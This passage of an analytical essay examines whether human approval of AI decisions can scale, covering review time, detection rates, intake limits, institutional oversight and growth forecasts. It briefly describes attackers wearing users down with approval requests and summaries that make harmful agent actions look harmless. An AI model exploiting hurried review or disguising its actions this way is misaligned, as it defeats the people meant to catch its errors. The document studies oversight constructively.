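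Naito proposes to control the workload without judging what the submissions contain. Software scores each submission by comparing features it can count, such as the number of patent claims, pages and references, with the usual figures in the field. The institution caps its reviewers' total time, say at 100 hours a week, and unfinished work waits. Anyone who exceeds the normal score or number of submissions must spend some of their own time on each excess submission. In Naito's example, they wait at an office that verifies their identity. The wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the limit, so a submission at eight times the limit requires a sixteen-hour wait.

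Waiting like this would be especially hard on people with disabilities or those who live far away. Naito describes it only to show that such a barrier is possible, and recommends trying submission limits, the score and the cap first. Some institutions already use similar measures. A large preprint server limited each submitter to two papers a month in 2026, and the European Patent Office charges extra for long applications. When the office introduced higher fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants wrote fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

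Naito ran 100,000 simulations comparing the full design with only adding review capacity. The design postponed overload in 91 percent of them, typically from the fifth year to the eighth. Even so, half of all demand exceeded capacity by the tenth year in the typical run. If applicants learned to get round the score within about six years, the advantage disappeared in most runs. Nobody has tried the whole system, so the results rest on assumptions about growth rates and the score's effect.

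There is better evidence that protecting review time matters. Naito cites research on US patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. An intake limit prevents that kind of decline and keeps a person in every decision that enters review, but it lowers throughput, so applicants wait longer.

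### Approving the system instead of each decision

Green doubts that better procedures can make case-by-case oversight work. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that most research contradicts the assumption that people can do this reliably. Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than making the predictions.

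Green also thinks many policies have contradictory requirements. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that never changes a sentence is useless.

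Green would make institutional oversight the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to publish a report showing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports any planned human oversight. The public would then review the report, and the agency could go ahead only after approval. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software became. Green's example is police facial recognition, where even perfect review of each match would not address objections to the surveillance itself.

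For permitted uses, an algorithm may decide mostly or entirely alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide without it. In the other permitted cases, people should do most of the deciding and use the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit.

This scrutiny happens once per system instead of once per decision. If officials and the public spend 1,000 hours reviewing an algorithm that makes a million decisions, that comes to 3.6 seconds per decision. They can find a bad design or purpose this way, but not that one borrower's payment went to the wrong account. Their approval also covers only the version they reviewed, so a major update would need another review.

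Institutions can rubber-stamp reports just as loan officers rubber-stamp files. Green's requirement for evidence makes this harder, especially if the evidence includes a detection rate for seeded errors. An agency that found its reviewers caught 13.6 percent of bad proposals would struggle to present those reviewers as a safeguard. Under Green's approach, a person's approval of each decision is no longer the main protection, though he doesn't want agencies simply to remove the reviewers.

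### Where guidance is heading

Guidance on AI agents increasingly recommends graduated autonomy, in which people approve actions at defined points and give the agent more freedom as it proves reliable. Those points depend on how risky, reversible and sensitive the actions are. Singapore's framework recommends approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and also when an agent behaves unusually or reaches a boundary the user has set.

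OpenAI built similar distinctions into Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. It was designed to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, require the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuse some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued to US officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person for review. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo them together, which reduces the harm from a mistake that gets through.

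An agent's good record justifies less freedom than it might seem to. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes fewer than one serious error in 100,000 actions, an organisation would need about 300,000 consecutive actions without one, all carefully checked and similar to the agent's future work. Attackers may also exploit the remaining approval steps. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect some to wear users down with requests or to describe harmful actions in summaries that make them look harmless.

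### Which remedies keep a person in every decision

Some remedies help reviewers catch more. Others replace individual approval with another kind of control for at least part of the work.

| Remedy | Main effect | Does a person approve each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Can raise d, and measure it | Yes |
| Judgement first | Can raise d, but lengthens each review | Yes |
| AI that assists the reviewer | Can raise d or shorten each review | Yes |
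| Limits on intake | Protect d by reducing volume | Yes, for everything admitted |
| Plans and batches | Cover many actions with one review | Only the plan or batch |
| Review by stakes or AI confidence | Directs time to the cases that need it | Only the selected cases |
| AI that approves safe proposals | Leaves fewer proposals for people | Only those it passes on |
| Audits in place of approval | Find recurring faults afterwards | No |
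| Institutional oversight | Keeps unsuitable systems out of use | Not necessarily |

With judgement-first review, reviewers may catch a larger share of bad proposals without catching more per hour. If each review takes ten minutes instead of three, the detection rate must more than triple for reviewers to catch more bad proposals per hour than before.

Reviewers' hours still limit throughput under any remedy that keeps a person in every decision. If better tools let each reviewer check ten times as many proposals with the same detection rate, and the AI's output doubles every year, the same staff can keep up for about 3.3 years. After that, the organisation must hire more reviewers, slow the AI down or let some decisions through without individual approval.

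## Whether the growth ceiling depends on real oversight

If reviewers sign proposals without reading them, the ceiling on growth should disappear along with the protection. The case for this has four premises:

1. Every decision that needs a person's approval takes some of that person's time, so the number of reviewers and the hours they work limit how many decisions an economy can make.
2. When AI systems propose more than reviewers have time for, either some proposals wait or reviewers spend less time on each.
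3. Reviewers who spend less time on each proposal catch fewer of the bad ones.
4. Human approval makes AI safer because reviewers catch bad proposals.

If all four are true, the same approval system cannot both keep an economy safe and let it grow faster than careful review would allow. A forecaster who expects an economy to run at machine speed with a signature on every decision is assuming that reviewers catch very little, so something else must keep that economy safe. A government that relies on approval for safety has to accept that decisions will be delayed by careful review.

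### Missed errors per hour

The number of bad decisions that one reviewer lets through in an hour is

missed errors per hour = p × (1 − d) / t

where p and d are the error and detection rates and t is the time per review in hours. In the earlier invented example of six-minute and 20-second reviews, with 1 percent of proposals bad and detection rates of 90 and 13.6 percent, the careful reviewer misses 0.01 bad proposals an hour and the hurried one about 1.56. That is about 156 times as many, because the hurried reviewer handles 18 times as many proposals and each bad one is 8.6 times as likely to pass.

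The hurried reviewer also catches more bad proposals per hour, 0.24 against 0.09, but only because they review far more proposals. A manager who counted catches would conclude that oversight had improved.

How useful the hurried reviewer is depends on what would otherwise happen to the proposals. Suppose 180 arrive in an hour, 1.8 of them bad on average, and there is one reviewer:

| Policy | Proposals decided | Bad decisions that take effect |
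|---|---|---|
| Read ten carefully, let the rest wait | 10 | 0.01 |
| Glance at all 180 | 180 | 1.56 |
| Read a random ten carefully, let the rest run | 180 | 1.71 |
| No review | 180 | 1.80 |

Glancing at every proposal is slightly better than reading a random ten and letting the rest run, but it prevents only 14 percent of the bad decisions. Making each proposal wait until it has been read carefully prevents nearly all of them, but the backlog grows by 170 proposals an hour. If a risk score can pick out ten proposals that are at least 2.7 times as likely as average to be bad, reading those ten carefully prevents more bad decisions than glancing at all 180.

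### Counting only the work that people can verify

Catalini and colleagues build a similar idea into their model of the whole economy. For work whose results can be measured, which people and AI agents can both do, useful capacity is

L_m = T_m + s_v × L_a

Here T_m is the time people spend on such work and L_a is the labour of AI agents. The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of the agents' work that people have the resources to check. The rest still counts as activity but adds nothing to useful capacity.

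Suppose people supply 100 units of work, agents supply 1,000, and people can verify 30 percent of the agents' work. Useful capacity is then 400 units, while recorded activity is 1,100. If the agents' work grows to 10,000 units but people can still verify only 300, the verifiable share falls to 3 percent and useful capacity stays at 400, while recorded activity rises to 10,100. Catalini and colleagues call this a "metric illusion", in which measured GDP soars as hidden problems build up. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) calls the outcome they fear a "hollow economy", in which firms choose agents that do well on visible measures such as speed and volume, and nobody properly checks the work.

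The ceiling in this example comes from my limit of 300 verified units, and the paper's equations contain no such limit.

The formal model counts a task as verifiable if one check stays within a fixed budget, but it does not include the total hours that all the checks would take. If the verifiable share stayed at 30 percent, a tenfold increase in agents' work would raise useful capacity to 3,100 units. The paper argues separately that the share must fall, because companies can multiply agents like any industrial product but not experts, and so will end up checking only samples.

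The equations do include a weaker constraint, which slows growth without setting a maximum. They combine useful capacity with a second input, the time and experience that people put into steering and checking. If the two inputs have equal weight and the human input stays fixed, raising useful capacity from 400 to 3,100 units multiplies effective labour by only 2.8.

In this model, signing off on work does not make it verifiable. If officers sign all 1,000 units unread, the company's records show that people checked everything, but useful capacity is no higher. Catalini and colleagues expect the same gap between records and reality at companies that use AI to check AI, if the two systems share blind spots.

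### Unchecked work that is 99 percent correct

Counting unverified work as worthless seems too harsh. If agents get 99 percent of it right, a company that uses it unchecked still gets a great deal of good work. The model has a separate term for the damage:

X_A = (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

Here τ, or alignment, measures how closely agents do what people intend, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of agents' work, a verifiable share of 30 percent and τ at 0.99, the damage is 7 units, which the model subtracts from the resources available for investment. The other 693 unverified units do no harm, but they don't count as useful capacity.

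A fuller account would subtract the harm done by bad work from the value of good work. If a good unit is worth 1, a bad one does h units of harm, and 1% of units are bad, an unchecked unit is worth 0.99 − 0.01 × h on average, which is positive unless h is 99 or more. With the same error rate, an unchecked action that earns $20 when right and costs $500 when wrong is worth $14.80 on average. If the mistake costs $5,000, the action loses $30.20 on average. Unchecked work can therefore bring real growth where mistakes do little harm, but human approval is not what makes that growth safe.

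Catalini and colleagues partly allow for this. Later they say only that unverified work is not "fully valid" capacity. They also give a formula for when an extra agent adds more to the economy than it takes away. If a verified unit of work adds one unit of output, the agent's alignment, τ, must be above 1 − s_v / (1 − s_v), where s_v is the share of work people can verify. That threshold is 57 percent when people can verify 30 percent of the work, and 97 percent when they can verify 3 percent. Agents that are 99 percent aligned become a net loss only when the verifiable share falls below about 1 percent.

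Their stronger reply is that perhaps nobody knows whether the figure is 99 percent. One of their examples is an AI-run hedge fund that earns steady profits by taking on a small risk of collapse. Every available measure looks excellent until the collapse, so people decide to trust the fund without knowing its error rate or how much harm each error would do.

### What growth forecasts assume about approval

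*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), written for RAND, a US research organisation, compares two extreme futures. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can replace workers and researchers and make copies of themselves. Across 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, economic growth averaged 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. By 2045 the Agent World economy was about 3.6 times as large as the Tool World one.

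The gap of 3.8 percentage points might look like the price of human approval, but approval does not appear in the equations. In both worlds,

output = K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65

where K is capital, A is technology and L is labour. In Agent World, L includes AI agents. In Tool World it includes only people, and AI helps by making researchers 10 to 90 percent more productive. The gap therefore measures the value of letting AI replace people. Sytsma's text mentions that AI in Tool World needs some human oversight, but no equation contains review times or detection rates. Agent World simply assumes that developers have solved the safety problems.

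An economy in which agents do the work and people approve it belongs to neither world, but the same equation gives a rough estimate of its output. Suppose 50 of every 100 people review agents' work, an agent is as productive as a person, and each hour of an agent's work takes six minutes to review. Each reviewer can cover ten agents, so the 500 agents and the 50 people who don't review are equivalent to 550 workers. With the same capital and technology, they produce about three times as much as 100 people would alone. If each review takes 20 seconds, a reviewer can cover 180 agents, and output is nearly 19 times what 100 people would produce alone.

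Careful approval therefore allows a large one-time increase in output. After that, labour can grow only as fast as the number of reviewers, unless reviews get shorter or agents more productive. In Sytsma's projections, the human workforce grows by 0.5 to 0.7 percent a year. Most of the 19-fold increase depends on reviewers barely checking what they approve.

Sytsma also estimated that, to make up for its slower growth until 2045, Tool World would need to provide safety and other benefits worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. A country that allowed autonomous agents and added a rubber stamp would avoid most of that loss of growth, but it would not get Tool World's safety.

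In the "Augmented Growth" scenario of the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030, but people stay in the loop for most of them. Growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s, and the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 percent a year.

This scenario is a narrative based on research and expert judgement, with no equation linking review to growth. In it, "in the loop" describes people who review outputs and also people who set high-level strategy, which is closer to being over the loop. Agents complete tasks that would take an expert a month or longer, so people are unlikely to approve each step. The narrative includes no information on how long reviews take or how many errors they catch. Some details suggest that reviewers might miss many of the errors, since AI errors are rare, workers' cognitive skills are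 declining and many people cannot do their jobs without AI.

The scenario still gets the highest score for security. The stated reasons are technical progress and international standards, not human approval. Shortages of computing power also hold back automation, so it is impossible to tell how much of the limit on growth comes from people.

Another scenario, "Transformation Economy", has equally capable AI, but people are out of the loop for most cognitive tasks. They keep final approval of major strategic decisions and override the AI less and less. Unemployment reduces consumer spending and much of the profit goes abroad, which cancels most of the UK's gains. Because these effects also reduce growth, comparing the two scenarios does not show how much approval slows it.

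| Forecast | Annual growth | Does it model approval? | How thorough is review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma, Tool World | 2.0% | No | Unspecified |
| Sytsma, Agent World | 5.8% | No | Unspecified; assumes AI is safe |
| UK, Augmented Growth | Up to about 2.9% in the 2030s | Describes it in words | Unspecified |

### Work that is cheap to check

The first premise matters less when checking is quick. Catalini and colleagues point out that people can safely use AI to find a mathematical proof, because checking a proof is much easier than discovering it and does not require knowing how the AI works. They also think chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code were early commercial successes because people can judge the results in seconds.

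Suppose a 20-second check of such work really catches 90 percent of errors. The reviewer then approves 18 times as many proposals as before with the same share of bad ones, so bad approvals rise from 0.01 to 0.18 an hour. To keep them at 0.01, the reviewer would have to catch 99.4 percent of errors.

Other work is expensive to check even if someone can read it quickly. In the model, the cost of verifying a task is the expert's wage multiplied by the time until the result is known, divided by the expert's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good investment. An expert who approves the investment is paid partly to answer for it during those years.

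Quick checks in some industries may not raise the growth ceiling for the whole economy. Clancy and Besiroglu debate a similar question about automation in *The Great Inflection?*. Clancy compares innovation to an assembly line, where the slowest task sets the pace. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the other half still take as long as before. If the people whose work was automated move to the remaining tasks, the whole process takes half as long. Besiroglu replies that machines can also do far more of the automated tasks, which partly makes up for the slow ones. He thinks output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks.

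Besiroglu's reply is weaker where a rule requires approval for every decision, because extra loan proposals cannot replace a required signature. Moving people into review helps only for a while. If 5 percent of workers are reviewers, moving everyone else into review would multiply capacity by 20. If AI output doubled every year, it would use up that increase in a little over four years.

Many of those people would also lack the expertise. Catalini and colleagues expect automation to remove the junior work through which people become experts, a problem they call the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, long-run expertise is proportional to practice time. If automation cut that time by 80 percent and nothing replaced it, expertise would eventually fall by 80 percent and each check would cost five times as much at the same wage. They propose simulated practice as a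 replacement.

### How much detection depends on time

The third premise clearly holds for reviews as short as the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that time pressure makes review worse. But the quality of a review does not depend on time alone. Better displays have helped people find errors faster with little change in accuracy, and extra time does not help a judge who cannot see the evidence behind an application.

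The trade-off may be fairly mild at speeds between a six-minute review and a 20-second glance. Suppose a two-minute review catches 85 percent of errors. Throughput would then be three times that of the six-minute review, with 4.5 times as many missed errors. An organisation might reasonably accept that where mistakes do little harm. Measuring the actual trade-off requires testing the same reviewers with seeded errors at several speeds, and the studies of approval described so far do not provide that data.

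### Safety from limits on the system

In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed requiring an AI system to ask a person for approval before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons, costs and benefits rather than just press "Okay", so the AI might need to teach them the background and even quiz them. If each approval took half an hour, one person could approve 12 actions in a six-hour day.

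Under the fourth premise, the safety of Schulman's proposal depends on the person's judgement. But an organisation can also make AI safer by limiting what it can do, for example by capping its spending. Replacing six-minute reviews with 20-second ones multiplies missed errors per hour by 156. If a limit also cuts the average harm from a bad decision from $10,000 to $64, the expected loss per hour stays the same. Growth can then be fast and safe, but the safety comes from the limit, because the person clicking "accept" still stops only 13.6 percent of bad proposals.

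A more reliable AI could have the same effect, but its error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 15,600. To be 95 percent confident of that rate, someone would need to check about 47,000 decisions carefully and find no errors.

Limits don't work for everything. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shutdown and rollback may fail with AI agents, particularly when their actions are irreversible. Some valuable work also requires the access that a limit would remove. For example, an agent can't take over updating a hospital's records if it isn't allowed to change them. Catalini and colleagues recommend combining better verification with systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can verify the results.

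### Whether institutions can hold volume down

The second premise leaves institutions a choice. They can protect the time for each decision by letting proposals wait, as courts and patent offices often do. Catalini and colleagues suggest a limit for AI agents that depends on how well people can check them:

L_a ≤ maximum acceptable damage / [(1 − τ) × (1 − s_v)]

If the maximum acceptable damage is 7 units, alignment is 99 percent and people can verify 30 percent of the work, agents may do 1,000 units of work. If better tools raise the verifiable share to 65 percent, the limit doubles to 2,000. This rule puts a ceiling on an economy's growth, but improving verification can raise it.

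Real oversight limits growth because it takes time, but a growth ceiling can also exist without any real oversight. Suppose an official signs every proposal unread, but only on Fridays. A project that needs ten approvals, each in a different week, takes at least nine weeks, however fast the machines are. The delay doesn't make the project safer. Similarly, Schulman thinks the most serious flaw in his own proposal is that regulators would come under pressure to stop AI from doing jobs it could do well. His example is the New York subway, which he says still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

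Schulman also expects strong pressure to drop human approval because it slows work down. Companies run by AI could operate much faster than those run by people, so a company that keeps people in the loop may lose to one that doesn't. Catalini similarly argues in an MIT Sloan article that competition makes societies unlikely to restrict AI to assisting people.

The strength of this pressure depends partly on who pays for mistakes. Suppose a reviewer costs $400 for a six-hour day. A six-minute review then costs $6.67 and a 20-second one costs 37 cents, so hurrying saves $6.30 per proposal. If 1 percent of proposals are bad, hurrying also raises the share of all proposals that are bad and still approved from 0.1 to 0.864 percent. Careful review is therefore cheaper for a company if each bad approval costs the company itself more than about $820.

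Suppose a wrongful account freeze does $5,000 of harm. If the lender pays for all of it, hurrying adds about $38 in expected losses to save $6.30, so the careful lender has lower costs. If the lender pays only a tenth, hurrying adds $3.80 to its losses and still saves $6.30. The hurried lender can then undercut the careful one, while borrowers bear most of the harm. Catalini and colleagues conclude more generally that when companies do not pay for failures, their spending on verification falls towards the minimum, and that strict liability or compulsory insurance can raise it.

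Liability is less effective when the harm takes years to appear or costs more than the company could pay. It also does little about foreign competitors. Catalini and colleagues model two rival economies that each care about being ahead of the other. If safety slows progress, the one that takes more care falls behind, so both take less care than they would if they agreed on a common standard.

If the law requires only a person's signature, companies under this pressure can keep the signature and shorten the review, which costs 37 cents per proposal in the example above. A law that also required reviewers to catch a minimum share of seeded errors would make that harder, and would apply equally to every competitor in its jurisdiction.
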